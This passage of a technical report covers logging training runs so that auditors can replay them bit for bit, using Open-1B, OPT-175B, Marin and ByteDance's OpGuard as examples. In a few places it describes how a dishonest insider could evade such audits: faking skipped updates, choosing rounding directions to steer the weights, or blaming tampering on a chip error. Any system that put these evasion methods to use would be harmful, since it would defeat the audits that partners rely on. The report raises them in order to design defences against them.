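Copying the generator's whole state instead of the seed made Python's random module and both NumPy interfaces produce the same fractions. PyTorch still differed because it builds each fraction from 24 bits of the generator's output instead of 32. The results were worse for Philox, the generator PyTorch uses on GPUs. NumPy moves Philox's counter forward before producing a number, TensorFlow uses up two numbers for each one it returns, and PyTorch returns one number out of every four and lets users set only half of the counter. After accounting for these differences, Bertrand and colleagues could match NumPy and TensorFlow to the original algorithm, but could not match PyTorch.

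The record should therefore name the library and its version alongside the seed. It should also include the seed the program actually used, because the configuration file may not mention one. AMD's guide to its training software, *Determinism and reproducibility*, lists a default seed of 1234 for one supported framework and no default for another, so an engineer who doesn't set a seed gets 1234 in the first and an unknown seed in the second. AMD recommends logging the full resolved configuration, meaning the settings in force after the program applies all defaults and overrides.

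### Running state and counters

Even with the same library and seed, the random numbers can change when the number of GPUs changes. The Mersenne Twister updates its internal state with every draw, so each number depends on how many draws came before it on the same processor.

A toy random number generator replaces each number x with the remainder of 5x + 3 after division by 16. Starting from 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15. If a training step needs one random number for each of eight sequences and a single GPU draws them all, sequence 5 gets 10. If two GPUs split the sequences evenly and both start from 7, sequences 5 to 8 get the same numbers as sequences 1 to 4, so programmers usually give each GPU its own seed. With seeds 7 and 8, the second GPU draws 11, 10, 5, 12, so sequence 5 gets 11 instead of 10.

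A counter-based generator computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i, so it has no running state. It works much like a hash function, but with lighter scrambling. If the position encodes the training step, the layer and the sequence, any machine can compute the number for sequence 5 without knowing which GPU handled it first. Philox is one such generator. According to *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing* (2026), John Salmon introduced it in 2011 and TensorFlow uses it by default. Its common version needs only 24 bytes, 8 for a key and 16 for the counter.

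Physicists use the same method in simulations where several processors hold copies of one atom. As *Communication-free and Parallel Simulation of Neutral Biodiversity Models* (2021) explains, each processor can compute the same random force from the atom's identifier and the time step, without exchanging messages. *OpenRAND* (2023), a library of such generators, takes a seed and a counter for each stream of numbers, so many programs have no random state to save.

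For Open-1B, Donaghy and colleagues added a counter-based random number generator to RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. It produces the same number at a given index on a CPU, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple GPU.

A counter-based algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because the surrounding program decides which position each draw gets. Bertrand and colleagues describe how PyTorch's version of Philox sets the counter: one part is the number's place in the output array, and another part goes up by one with every call. Adding a line that draws one random sample for debugging would therefore change every later number, as it would with a generator that keeps a running state. The record must include the program's rule for assigning positions.

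### Where training uses random numbers

Open-1B uses less randomness than many runs.

| Use | When it happens | In Open-1B's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | once, before the first step | counter-based generator (Philox) |
| Shuffling the data | throughout, in the data loader | generators seeded from the run's seed, 42 |
| Dropout | inside each step | none |
| Stochastic rounding | when the program stores a number in a coarse format | none |
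| Sampling text | when a model writes its own training data | none |

Dropout is the hardest of these to log directly because it takes so many random draws. OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, used dropout throughout. It had 96 layers, with 12,288 values per token in each layer, and was trained on batches of about two million tokens. One dropout mask per layer, at one bit per value, would take about 295 GB for a single training step, while the tokens in the same batch would take 8 MB. A developer can therefore store the tokens but has to regenerate the masks from a rule.

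Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities set by its distance from each neighbouring value. For example, it rounds 1.3 to 1 with 70% probability and to 2 with 30% probability, so the average stays at 1.3. Engineers use it to keep low-precision training stable. Gensyn had a stability problem because Open-1B does most of its arithmetic in 8-bit integers. Stochastic rounding would have required adding a counter-based random number generator to the optimizer, so the team instead recomputed the spacing of the 8-bit grid from the current weights at every step. This method uses no random draws and takes about 2% of step time.

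The only random draws in Open-1B's training steps are those that chose the data. The run is good evidence that outsiders can regenerate a shuffle and initial weights. It doesn't show whether they can regenerate dropout masks across tens of thousands of steps, although a counter-based generator should make that possible.

### Steps, tokens and Open-1B's schedule

A schedule is a rule that sets the learning rate, the batch size or the weight of some term in the loss as training proceeds. Open-1B's learning rate rises in a straight line to a peak of 0.00045 over the first 667 steps, then falls along half a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. If T is the number of tokens consumed so far, the usual formula for the falling part is

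η(T) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(π(T − T_w) ÷ (T_end − T_w)))

where T_w is the token count at the end of the rise, about 2.1 billion, and T_end is 400 billion.

Many schedules count steps instead of tokens, and the two kinds give different values once the batch size changes. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps of 100 tokens, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 1 to 0, and the engineers double the batch size at step 500. By step 600 the run has consumed 70,000 of its 100,000 tokens, so a token-based schedule gives a learning rate of 0.3, while a step-based one gives 0.4. The token-based rate reaches zero at step 750, but the step-based rate doesn't reach zero until step 1,000, when the run has consumed 150,000 tokens, 50% more than planned.

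A record that contains only "linear decay over the run" does not show whether the learning rate schedule is measured in steps or tokens. OPT-175B used both, raising the learning rate over 2,000 steps and lowering it over 300 billion tokens. Gensyn measured the Open-1B schedule in tokens because it planned to raise the batch size twice. It published the token count at which each increase would happen, so anyone can check the schedule against the reported length of the run.

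| Phase | Tokens in the phase | Tokens per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 4 billion | 3,145,728 | 1,271.6 |
| Main | 356 billion | 4,718,592 | 75,446.2 |
| Late | 40 billion | 9,437,184 | 4,238.6 |
| Total | 400 billion | | 80,956.4 |

The reported total is 80,957 steps. The difference arises because a run cannot stop partway through a step. If each phase continues until a step reaches its boundary, the phases take 1,272, 75,446 and 4,239 steps, which add up to the reported total.

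Donaghy and colleagues also list the step at which the run passed each of nine milestones, from 10 billion tokens to 400 billion. The same calculation reproduces all nine. For example, the 1,272 warm-up steps use 4.001 billion tokens, and the next 5.999 billion take 1,271.3 steps of the main phase, so the run passes 10 billion tokens at step 2,544, as reported.

A partner in a joint run could do this check with a calculator. The check would reveal a single doubled batch in the main phase, because the run would reach each later milestone in that phase one step early. It would miss a change to the learning rate, which doesn't affect the token count.

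### Rules that react to the run

Some settings depend on what happens during training, so nobody can list their values in advance. Gradient clipping is the most common. If the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold c, the program scales the whole gradient down to norm c. With c = 1, as in Open-1B, a gradient of norm 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Open-1B's program clipped the gradient on 343 steps, 0.42% of the run. An auditor doesn't need a list of those steps, because a replay computes the same gradients and clips them on the same steps.

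Other rules depend on earlier steps. OPT-175B kept its weights in a 16-bit format, in which very small gradients round to zero, so the software multiplied the loss by a scale factor before computing gradients and divided the gradients by it afterwards. The software adjusted the factor based on whether recent numbers had overflowed. A replay that starts partway through the run needs the factor's value at that step.

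To handle sudden spikes, Open-1B's training program skipped five updates whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded 5. Gensyn reports that two batches triggered this rule, with norms of 5.78 at step 1,782 and 6.88 at step 43,737, so the run skipped ten updates. The training record could include the rule, the two events or both.

The written description of the rule seems to be incomplete. Gensyn gives the largest gradient norm of the run as 7.06, at step 247, during the warm-up. That is well above the threshold of 5, but it isn't one of the two triggers. The program presumably had a further condition, such as an exemption for the warm-up. An auditor can look for the condition in the training code, which Gensyn released. A program written only from the description would skip five updates at step 247, and its results would not match the original run after that.

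An auditor checking a single step also needs the recorded events. Someone re-running only step 1,784 would see an ordinary gradient and apply the update, unless the record showed that the step fell within a skipped stretch. The events matter even more when the replay only has to match the original within a tolerance, because hardware noise could turn a norm of 4.9999 into 5.0001, and the replay would then skip five updates that the original run applied.

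If the record lists skipped updates but not the rule for skipping them, an insider could log a false spike to stop the model from learning from any batch they chose, and a replay that followed the log would match. If the record also holds the rule, the auditor can check that the gradient really was above the threshold. The record therefore needs both, and logging ten skipped updates takes almost no storage.

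The rule must also specify whether the program discards a skipped step's batch or reuses it later, and whether it updates the optimizer's running averages or freezes them. Open-1B's milestones show that its skipped batches were discarded. If the token count had not advanced during the skipped steps, every milestone after step 1,782 would have come at least five steps later than reported.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

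People also change settings by hand. OPT-175B is the best-known early case because Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* announced the release of the team's development notes, including the full logbook.

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that, over two months on the 992 GPUs that trained the model, hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts and, by their estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the logbook, the job was running between 51.7% and 58.9% of the time.

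When the loss diverged, the team also lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, which they did more than once. Early in the run they cut the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.3. They switched from AdamW to plain gradient descent, then switched back when progress stalled. They also reset the loss scale and moved to a newer version of Megatron, the library that split the model across GPUs.

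No rule would reproduce these decisions. The team looked for a restart checkpoint where the loss scale was still healthy and after which the model's internal values shrank instead of growing, so the choice depended on knowing what happened next. The paper charts the learning rate the run actually followed, which differs from the planned schedule.

The logbook helps an outsider understand why the run went as it did, but it isn't enough to replay the run. The paper lists the trained models, the code and the logbook as releases. A replay would also need the training data in its original order, the checkpoint used for each restart, and the state of the dropout random number generators at each checkpoint.

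### Marin's changes in public

Marin develops language models in the open. Its developers start a run before they have settled every detail and change the recipe as they learn. Their retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model lists most of the changes with step numbers.

| Step | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 18,500 | batch from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences | fewer chips available |
| 21,010 | batch back to 8,192 | move to a different chip cluster |
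| about 56,400 | clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 | spikes in the loss |
| 72,233 | limit on unusually large updates switched on | spikes continued |
| about 74,000 to 80,000 | that limit off | accident |
| 80,000 | new model design, started from the old weights | spikes became unavoidable |
| 160,000 | new data mixture and new shuffling method | planned final phase, second attempt |
| about 174,000 | Python code dataset added | not stated |

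The batch sizes pass the same kind of test as Open-1B's schedule. At 4,096 tokens per sequence, they give 2.679 trillion tokens for the first 80,000 steps, matching Marin's reported figure.

Some entries are too vague for a replay. "About 56,400" could mean any of hundreds of steps, and a replay that changes the threshold at the wrong one will diverge from the record as soon as a gradient norm falls between 0.2 and 1.0. Marin also had a rule that skipped updates more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128, but the retrospective doesn't give the step at which the team switched it on. The public experiment pages it links to may narrow down both steps. A record that listed only decisions would miss the accidental gap. It would show the limit as active from step 72,233 onwards, and a replay based on it would fail within the gap.

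Marin also changed its preprocessing to remove a file of questions from a mathematics test, but the cluster kept using a previously stored copy, so the model still trained on the questions. Marin later discarded those 32,000 steps and retrained from step 160,000. Both the person who requests a change and the program that applies it therefore need to log it.

Restarts also split the run into branches. At step 80,000 the team tried rebuilding the optimizer state, then switching to a different optimizer, and abandoned both before changing the model's design. The rebuilt state had to include the recent history of update sizes, because the limit on large updates depends on that history. The published model descends from only one of these branches. A record should identify the parent checkpoint of every branch, including abandoned ones, so that an auditor can trace the final weights back to the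 start of the run.

Even with exact step numbers, an outsider would probably not get a bitwise match, because the run switched to an older generation of Google's AI chips at step 21,010. According to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the move also required a small change to how the program saves memory. An auditor could use the public data and code to repeat a segment approximately, but checking for a match within a tolerance has the weaknesses described earlier.

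It also matters when developers write the log. Marin wrote its retrospective on an earlier 8-billion-parameter model after the run, and warns that the document may contain minor inaccuracies. For its current run, the team is documenting the architecture, data and predicted loss on public pages while training proceeds. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token, due to train on 18 trillion tokens. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) gives 1 December as the planned end of pre-training. A public log written during the run is harder to revise afterwards, although an insider can still leave a change out of it.

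### Open-1B's restarts

Gensyn seems to have avoided changing Open-1B's recipe partway through. Its engineers ran into two instabilities, one after about 2,000 steps and another that built up from about step 25,000. They compare the faulty runs with corrected ones and describe a single recipe for the released run. Engineering problems still split that run into seven segments.

At each break, the cluster resumed from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the team checked the hashes of those steps against the earlier ones. If a crash came after step 12,345, for example, the cluster would load the checkpoint from step 12,300 and repeat 45 steps. A missing optimizer average, a misplaced data cursor or a setting that had reverted to its default would normally cause a mismatch within a step or two, so testing whether a checkpoint is complete this way takes little compute.

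However, the test covers little of the run. With checkpoints every 100 steps, six restarts repeat fewer than 600 of the 80,957 steps. The same staff also ran the test on their own cluster. It cannot detect a change that takes effect after the repeated steps end, such as a setting altered during a restart but timed to apply a thousand steps later. To detect such a change, a partner needs to replay later steps with the settings recorded for those steps.

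### An entry for an intervention

A replay applies every recorded change, harmful or not, so the record should also give people enough information to judge the changes. The table shows how an entry for Marin's tighter clipping threshold might look. The exact step and the partners' names are invented for illustration.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| First step with the new value | 56,400 |
| Tokens consumed before that step | 1.887 trillion |
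| Parent checkpoint | none, changed without a restart |
| Setting | clipping threshold for the gradient norm |
| Old value | 1.0 |
| New value | 0.2 |
| Reason | loss spikes follow gradients far above the usual norm of 0.2 |
| Author | engineer at partner A |
| Approver | engineer at partner B |

When the training program applies a manual change, it should record the step, the token count, and the old and new values, and people should fill in the rest of the entry. Labeling the step "first step with the new value" makes clear whether a change at step 56,400 affects that step or the next. When code makes the change, as in Marin's conversion of old weights to a new model design, the entry should contain a hash of the code instead of the new value.

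The person who approves a manual change should work for a different partner from its author, and both can sign the entry so that neither can later deny their part in it. If a thousand GPUs are sitting idle at night, an engineer may have to act before anyone from the other partner can approve the change. The entry can then leave the approver blank until someone has reviewed the change. Auditors should replay the segments that follow such entries first, then choose others at random.

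## Recording the code, the libraries and the order of arithmetic

The step function also depends on the program P, and the training script is only its top layer. The script calls a framework such as PyTorch, which calls Nvidia's libraries for multiplying matrices and passing data between GPUs. Those libraries start kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. A change in any layer can change the weights.

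### Identifying the program

| Part of the program | What to log | What a replay could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | commit hash and any uncommitted changes | runs the official version, not the one engineers had edited |
| Libraries and system files | digest of the container image | installs a newer library that rounds differently |
| Compiler | version and options | combines multiplications and additions differently |
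| GPU driver | version on every machine | starts different kernels |
| Kernel libraries | versions of the matrix, neural-network and communication libraries | adds numbers in a different order |
| Environment flags | every variable set when the job starts | leaves a determinism setting off |

Git, the usual system for storing source code, identifies each saved version (a commit) by a hash of its contents. If an engineer edits a file on the cluster and starts the job without committing the edit, the commit hash doesn't identify the code that ran. The launch program can save the difference between the running files and the commit, usually a few kilobytes of text, or block the job until someone commits the edit.

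A container image packages a program with its libraries and system files, so one digest covers them all. The record should contain the digest as well as the image's name, since a name like "training:latest" can refer to a new image every week. The GPU driver is normally installed on the host machine, so the digest doesn't cover it. A large cluster may also run several driver versions at once, for instance during an upgrade.

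Environment flags are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Engineers easily overlook them because they often appear in no source file. Zhou and colleagues set one that fixes the working memory of cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix multiplication library, because cuBLAS may otherwise change the order of its sums from run to run. In one production bug they describe, ByteDance engineers spent three days on gradients that kept changing because nobody had switched on a determinism setting. In another case, from an open-source project, two versions of the same library gave different results for the same image because they rounded in a different order.

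One proposal for a standard list comes from Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. They want developers to attach six signed claims to a model:

1. Data: dataset identifiers, versions or digests, and the sampling policy.
2. Code: training scripts, configuration and commits.
3. Environment: exact package versions, the container digest and the versions of critical libraries.
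4. Settings: optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form.
5. Computing hardware: chip type and the versions of drivers and tools, also hashed.
6. Run details: start and end times, a checksum of the logs and digests of the output files.

Each claim comes with a digital signature and the digest of the file it describes, so nobody can attach it to a different model. A company could check the claims automatically before letting a model into its systems.

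The list would help with that decision, but it isn't enough for a replay. It leaves out uncommitted changes, environment flags, the kernels that the libraries selected, the arrangement of the GPUs and the way they summed their gradients. The hashed claims are also a problem, because an auditor can use a hash to confirm a guess about the driver version but needs the version itself to install the driver. Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper includes a plan for evaluating the idea but no results yet.

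### Versions or a hash of the compiled program

A version number does not reliably identify the code that ran. Two engineers who compile the same source with the same compiler get different programs if one of them selects an option for faster but less exact arithmetic. Hashing the compiled code distinguishes the two programs because the hash depends on their instructions. It would also reveal that somebody had replaced a library without changing its version number.

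However, a hash can't replace the list. An auditor can't rebuild a program from its hash, and compiled code is hard to read, so the partners need the source to see what the program does. Some of the code doesn't exist when the job starts, because PyTorch's compile mode and Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, generate kernels while the program runs. A compiled library may also contain several kernels for the same operation, and an auditor can't tell from the library's hash which one ran.

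It is better to record both. The developer can keep the container image, which is tiny compared with the training corpus, along with the versions, options and flags. The training program can hash each library file when it loads it and each kernel when it generates it. If the auditor's hash for a library differs from the recorded one, the auditor can fix the installation before using any GPU time. Matching hashes give no protection if somebody tampered with the compiler or a library before the run began, a problem covered in a later section.

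### Why the same code gives different bits

Two runs with the same container, driver and flags can still produce different weights, partly because libraries choose kernels while the program runs. cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network operations, can time several kernels for the same operation and keep the fastest, a process called autotuning. Other work on the machine can affect which kernel is fastest, and two kernels may add the same numbers in a different order. Zhou and colleagues turn off autotuning and TF32, a mode in which the GPU drops digits from 32-bit numbers to multiply them faster.

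cuBLAS gives reproducible results only with the same software version, the same GPU architecture and the same number of streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of processing units inside a GPU. Two cards of the same generation can therefore disagree if one has more of these blocks.

Another reason is the fused multiply-add. Training consists largely of operations of the form a × b + c, which a chip can do in two ways. It can compute the whole expression and round once (fused), or it can round the product, add c and round again. If a machine keeps three significant digits, with a = b = 1.01 and c = −1.02, the fused method gives 0.0001 and the other gives 0.

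- Fused: 1.0201 − 1.02 = 0.0001.
- Separate: 1.0201 rounds to 1.02, and 1.02 − 1.02 = 0.

The compiler normally chooses between them, and compilers for different chips choose differently. The results usually differ by one unit in the last digit, but the gap can be larger when two nearly equal numbers cancel, as they do here.

Division causes a similar problem when a program averages gradients. According to Donaghy and colleagues, a CPU divides and rounds correctly, while Nvidia's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal. With three digits, 2.00 ÷ 3 gives 0.667, but 2.00 × 0.333 gives 0.666. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the divisor is a power of two. Results can also differ because Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, whereas CPUs and Nvidia GPUs keep them by default.

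### Adding gradients across GPUs

NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, often arranges the GPUs in a ring to add their gradients. It cuts the gradient into pieces and passes each piece round the ring, with each GPU adding its share. The pieces start at different GPUs, so their orders of addition differ. NCCL can also use a tree, in which GPUs add their shares in pairs and then add the sums of the pairs. With four GPUs, a ring computes ((g₀ + g₁) + g₂) + g₃ for a piece that starts at GPU 0, while a tree computes (g₀ + g₁) + (g₂ + g₃), and the two can round differently.

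Unless engineers fix the reduction algorithm, NCCL selects one to suit the cluster. At ByteDance, the loss once drifted on one type of machine because NCCL had used a different reduction tree there. Engineers took three days to find the cause by hand.

Open-1B's developers define the order completely. In the main phase of the run, each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches of four sequences in every step. Donaghy and colleagues sum the gradients in three stages:

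1. Each GPU adds the gradients of its own small batches in order.
2. The eight GPUs in each machine add their totals, starting with GPU 0 and ending with GPU 7.
3. The six machines add their totals in pairs: 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5. The first two pairs then combine, and the third pair joins them.

An auditor with a single GPU runs all 288 small batches one after another and adds the gradients in the same groups. A full gradient takes about 6.4 GB in 32-bit numbers, so holding all six machines' totals in memory would take 39 GB. The replay program adds two totals as soon as both are ready to combine and moves idle ones to disk, so it never holds more than two in memory.

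The third stage shows how hard it is to specify an order in words. When the number of machines isn't a power of two, some groups are left over at the end. The paper's explanation combines the largest leftover group first, while its pseudocode starts with the smallest. This makes no difference with six machines, because only two groups remain and a + b always equals b + a. With seven machines, three groups would remain, and the two orders could give different weights. An auditor should therefore follow the released code.

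The record needs a new entry whenever the GPU layout changes, even though Open-1B's data order doesn't depend on the layout. On 24 GPUs, each GPU would have added up the gradients from twelve small batches instead of six, which would have changed the rounding and therefore the weights.

| What the record must name | Value in Open-1B |
|---|---|
| Machines, and GPUs in each | 6 machines with 8 GPUs each |
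| Small batches per GPU in each step | 4, 6 or 12, depending on the phase |
| Sequences in a small batch | 4 |
| Order of addition within a machine | GPU 0 to GPU 7 |
| Order of addition between machines | pairs, then pairs of pairs |
| Method of averaging | multiplication by a reciprocal |
| Number format for the sum | 32-bit floating point |

For models too large for one GPU, the record should also include how the model is split. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across several GPUs, which changes the order of the sums inside the layers as well as between GPUs. If the run uses NCCL, the record should name NCCL's algorithm and protocol, the network layout, and the sizes of the blocks in which the software groups gradients.

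Fixing the order of arithmetic takes extra time. In Gensyn's tests on 804 MB of data, its collective operation took 1.13 times as long as NCCL's on two machines, 1.59 times as long on four and 3.54 times as long on six. NCCL's ring sends the data in small pieces, while Gensyn's method sends all of it at every stage and needs extra stages when the number of machines isn't a power of two. The slowdown might therefore be smaller on eight machines than on six.

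### What ByteDance controls, and a bug at step 3,080

OpGuard, ByteDance's debugging system, removes many of the sources of this variation from ordinary production software. Besides the seeds, library settings and order of sums mentioned earlier, Zhou and colleagues fix the order of the data and restore the complete state of a run that starts from a checkpoint. When two runs split their matrices differently, a simulator makes every GPU do the full computation.

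The engineers don't fix the timing of CPU or GPU threads, and they leave custom kernels as written. Forcing every thread into a set schedule can slow training severely. They also argue that a correct kernel gives the same result whatever the timing. If timing changes even one bit of the result, the kernel has a bug, and they want to see it.

The bug that began at step 3,080 was of this kind. The faulty kernel calculated the gradient for the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. A race condition on one GPU corrupted a few entries of that gradient, and the optimizer then applied the error to the table. At the next step, the model read the damaged rows, and the error spread to the GPUs sharing the table and then to later layers. By the time the loss visibly diverged, most GPUs held wrong values. Engineers had looked for the fault in the step where the symptoms appeared,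 but it had occurred in the backward pass of the previous step.

When the bug returned in a later run, at about step 1,535, the engineers used OpGuard to find it in about 15 minutes. The bug was in a PyTorch kernel and had been there for seven years.

An auditor who replayed step 3,080 from a perfect record would probably have found a mismatch, even though nobody had tampered with the run. OpGuard's policy of leaving timing alone suits debugging because it exposes such bugs. But under that policy, the partners in an audit may not learn that a step can't be replayed until someone tries.

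Reliable time records exist for 11 of the 20 production bugs. Engineers took between four hours and 14 days to find these 11 by hand and, by their own estimates, 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. When Zhou and colleagues removed the determinism settings and compared the runs with a tolerance instead, OpGuard pinpointed only 10 of the 20 bugs at a tolerance of 0.00001 and 7 at 0.001, which supports the case for bitwise matching.

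Fingerprinting every operation made training about 1.8 to 1.95 times slower. The default mode, which skips operations that engineers trust, made it 1.25 to 1.45 times slower. A third mode, which checks only data passing between processors, slowed training by about 1% at most. These measurements used jobs on 8 to 512 processors, while the run with the bug at step 3,080 used about a thousand GPUs. Zhou and colleagues call the determinism settings lightweight but don't report their slowdown separately. Because cuBLAS is reproducible only within one GPU architecture, the settings mainly suit audits on the same type of chip.

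### One order of arithmetic on every chip

Gensyn uses RepOps, its library of reproducible operations, to make a replay match on a different type of chip. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip. It never fuses multiplication and addition into one step, and it turns numbers extremely close to zero into zero because Apple's GPUs do. Donaghy and colleagues describe the general rule as adopting the behaviour of the least capable machine.

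This approach shortens the record because the auditor no longer has to match the original chip, driver or choice of kernels. The record must still include the RepOps version and the GPU layout. RepOps is proprietary, so auditors depend on Gensyn for it.

Fixing the order of arithmetic slows training. Gensyn trained the same model in three ways, with the same data and batch size and without computing step hashes, and measured tokens processed per second.

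| Cluster | PyTorch, bfloat16 | RepOps, bfloat16 | RepOps, mostly 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 machine (8 GPUs) | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 6 machines (48 GPUs) | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On one machine, PyTorch was 12.2 times faster than RepOps in the same number format. Little else differs between the two, so this is the best estimate of how much reproducible arithmetic slows a program with current kernels. Open-1B's 8-bit integers reduced the gap to 6.8 times. Integer sums don't round, so their order doesn't matter, and this probably helps RepOps use the chip's fast multiplication units. The 6.8 figure therefore compares a reproducible program with an ordinary one whose number format takes more compute.

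On six machines, PyTorch was 5.2 times as fast as the 8-bit version of RepOps, down from 6.8 times on one machine. The gap narrowed because PyTorch lost more of its speed to Gensyn's slow network, keeping 66% of its single-machine efficiency compared with 86% for RepOps. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to 6.8.

The 8-bit format also changed the model's training loss. After 400 billion tokens, it differed by about 0.2 from that of the PyTorch version, whose final loss was about 2.6.

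Gensyn expects further optimization to reduce the overhead. At the current ratios, a three-month PyTorch run would take 16 to 20 months or need five to seven times as many chips, and a frontier developer is unlikely to accept either.

### Logging how numbers were rounded

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) let each GPU add in its own order and recorded the rounding instead of the order. The trainer computes each layer in 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 digits, and rounds the results to 32 bits before the next layer. An auditor with a different GPU does the same. The trainer's and auditor's 64-bit results differ in the last few digits, but rounding nearly always removes the difference.

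Rounding fails to make the trainer's and auditor's results match when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. For example, if both round to two decimal places, the trainer might get 0.12501 and round it up to 0.13, while the auditor gets 0.12499 and rounds it down to 0.12. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs "up" for that number. The auditor sees that their own rounding went down and changes 0.12 to 0.13.

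If the auditor copied the trainer's rounding direction every time, it would cause new errors. Suppose the trainer gets 0.11999 and the auditor gets 0.12001. Both correctly round to 0.12, the trainer's result up and the auditor's down, but an auditor who copied "up" would get 0.13. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when a result is very close to a number that the shorter format can hold. Srivastava and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each kind of layer by comparing the results of different GPUs on random inputs.

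The trainer can't know which results will cause problems on a future auditor's GPU, so the log needs an entry for every number each layer produces, both when making predictions and when calculating gradients. Each entry has only three possible values, so five entries fit into one byte.

| One training step | ResNet-50, an image model (23 million parameters) | GPT-2 (117 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
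| Log at one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log after packing | 105 MB | 22 MB |
| Log after packing, coarser rounding and compression | 91 MB | 18 MB |
| Entries the auditor used to correct a number | about 25 | about 21 |
| Time without the method | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

With these logs, training runs matched bit for bit between any two of three Nvidia GPU types. The team also had to write its own dropout routine, because PyTorch's random numbers agreed across GPUs only for arrays of up to 40,960 values. As arrays grew beyond that size, one GPU type after another began to give different numbers.

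The time comparison may understate the slowdown. Its baseline leaves out only the rounding and the disk writes, so it would still include the slower higher-precision arithmetic, which the paper lists as a separate limitation. Large models train mostly in 16-bit formats, and AI chips are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic. A version of the method for 16-bit models could calculate in 32 bits, but the experiments tested only calculating in 64 bits and rounding to 32.

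Storage is a bigger obstacle. Each GPT-2 step used eight sequences of 64 tokens, so the smallest log took about 35 KB per token. At that rate, Open-1B's 400 billion tokens would need about 14 petabytes, nearly 9,000 times as much as logging the tokens themselves. The true figure would be higher because Open-1B has more and wider layers than GPT-2.

The auditor used only about 21 of 92 million entries, so a trainer who could predict the difficult cases would need to store almost none of them. Srivastava and colleagues suggest this for future work. They also found that clearing the last five bits of every 32-bit number made the GPUs agree without corrections in both tasks, though a longer run might still produce a result close to a rounding boundary.

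A trainer could also save storage by writing the log only when an auditor asks for it. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results, so the trainer could re-run the segment the auditor chose and write its log then. The trainer would still have to use the rounding method throughout the original run.

A dishonest trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use could manipulate the log by choosing whether to round each difficult number up or down. With n such numbers, the trainer could pick the most favorable of up to 2ⁿ different models. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives little room for planting a particular backdoor, because every option comes from the agreed data and settings. In their tests, GPU differences moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the data order moved them by 133. They leave a full analysis to future work. An auditor can also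 count the corrections, since a step that needs thousands instead of about twenty would be suspicious.

The experiments used one GPU at a time, with training across several GPUs left for later work. For a large joint run, it currently seems cheaper to avoid the problem by using determinism settings and keeping some chips of the original type for audits. The partners would have to agree on who stores those chips and who has access to them.

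### Silent hardware errors

A silent hardware error can make an honest run impossible to replay. Zhou and colleagues describe a case at ByteDance in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to some of its many sub-networks, called experts. A processor flipped one bit and sent a token to the wrong group of experts. About 30 operations later, the sizes of two arrays didn't match and the program crashed. Engineers had worked on the problem by hand for 14 days.

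That error was noticeable because it caused a crash, which a wrong digit in a gradient usually would not. Vendors' health checks can miss such faults. All 21 machines that OpGuard caught corrupting data had passed these checks, and stress tests later confirmed the faults.

If a chip makes an unnoticed error at step 40,000, the auditor's replay matches the record at step 39,999 and fails at step 40,000. If the auditor then continues from the recorded weights, step 40,001 matches again, because those weights already include the error. An insider who secretly altered the weights once would leave the same pattern and could blame a faulty chip.

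The auditor can start by replaying the failed step several times on different machines. If the replays differ from each other, the likely cause is a timing bug like the one at step 3,080. If they match each other but not the record, the cause is probably a hardware error or tampering. Matching replays are weaker evidence than differing ones, because some timing bugs appear only on a full-size cluster. Hardware faults can also disappear on a smaller cluster. ByteDance could not reproduce one failure from a 1,024-machine job on 512 machines, because the faulty machine wasn't among them.

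To help distinguish faults from tampering, the developer can save a digest of each GPU's gradient before the GPUs add their gradients together, along with that GPU's serial number. For Open-1B, the digests would have taken about 124 MB over the whole run. If only one GPU's gradient differs from the replay, the partners know which chip to test. If every gradient matches but the updated weights differ, the fault or tampering came later in the step.

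The best time to deal with a hardware error is during the run. OpGuard's lightest mode runs continuously alongside training and isolates suspect machines. The developer could then discard the affected step, repeat it on a healthy machine and record the event, so the final weights would come only from correct steps.

If the partners find the error only later, they can mark the step with an entry like this one, whose details are invented.

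| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Step | 40,000 |
| Chip | GPU 17, with its serial number |
| Difference | 1 number in that GPU's gradient, 1 bit flipped |
| Recorded value | saved in full |
| Replayed value | the same on three other machines |
| Chip test | 2 errors in 10 million repetitions |
| Confirmed by | one engineer from each partner |

If the record includes the wrong value, the auditor can test the explanation by replaying the step with that value inserted where the chip supposedly produced it. If the result matches the recorded weights bit for bit, that one error accounts for the whole difference. An insider could still have planted the value, but changing a single number gives much less control over a model than freely changing all its weights.

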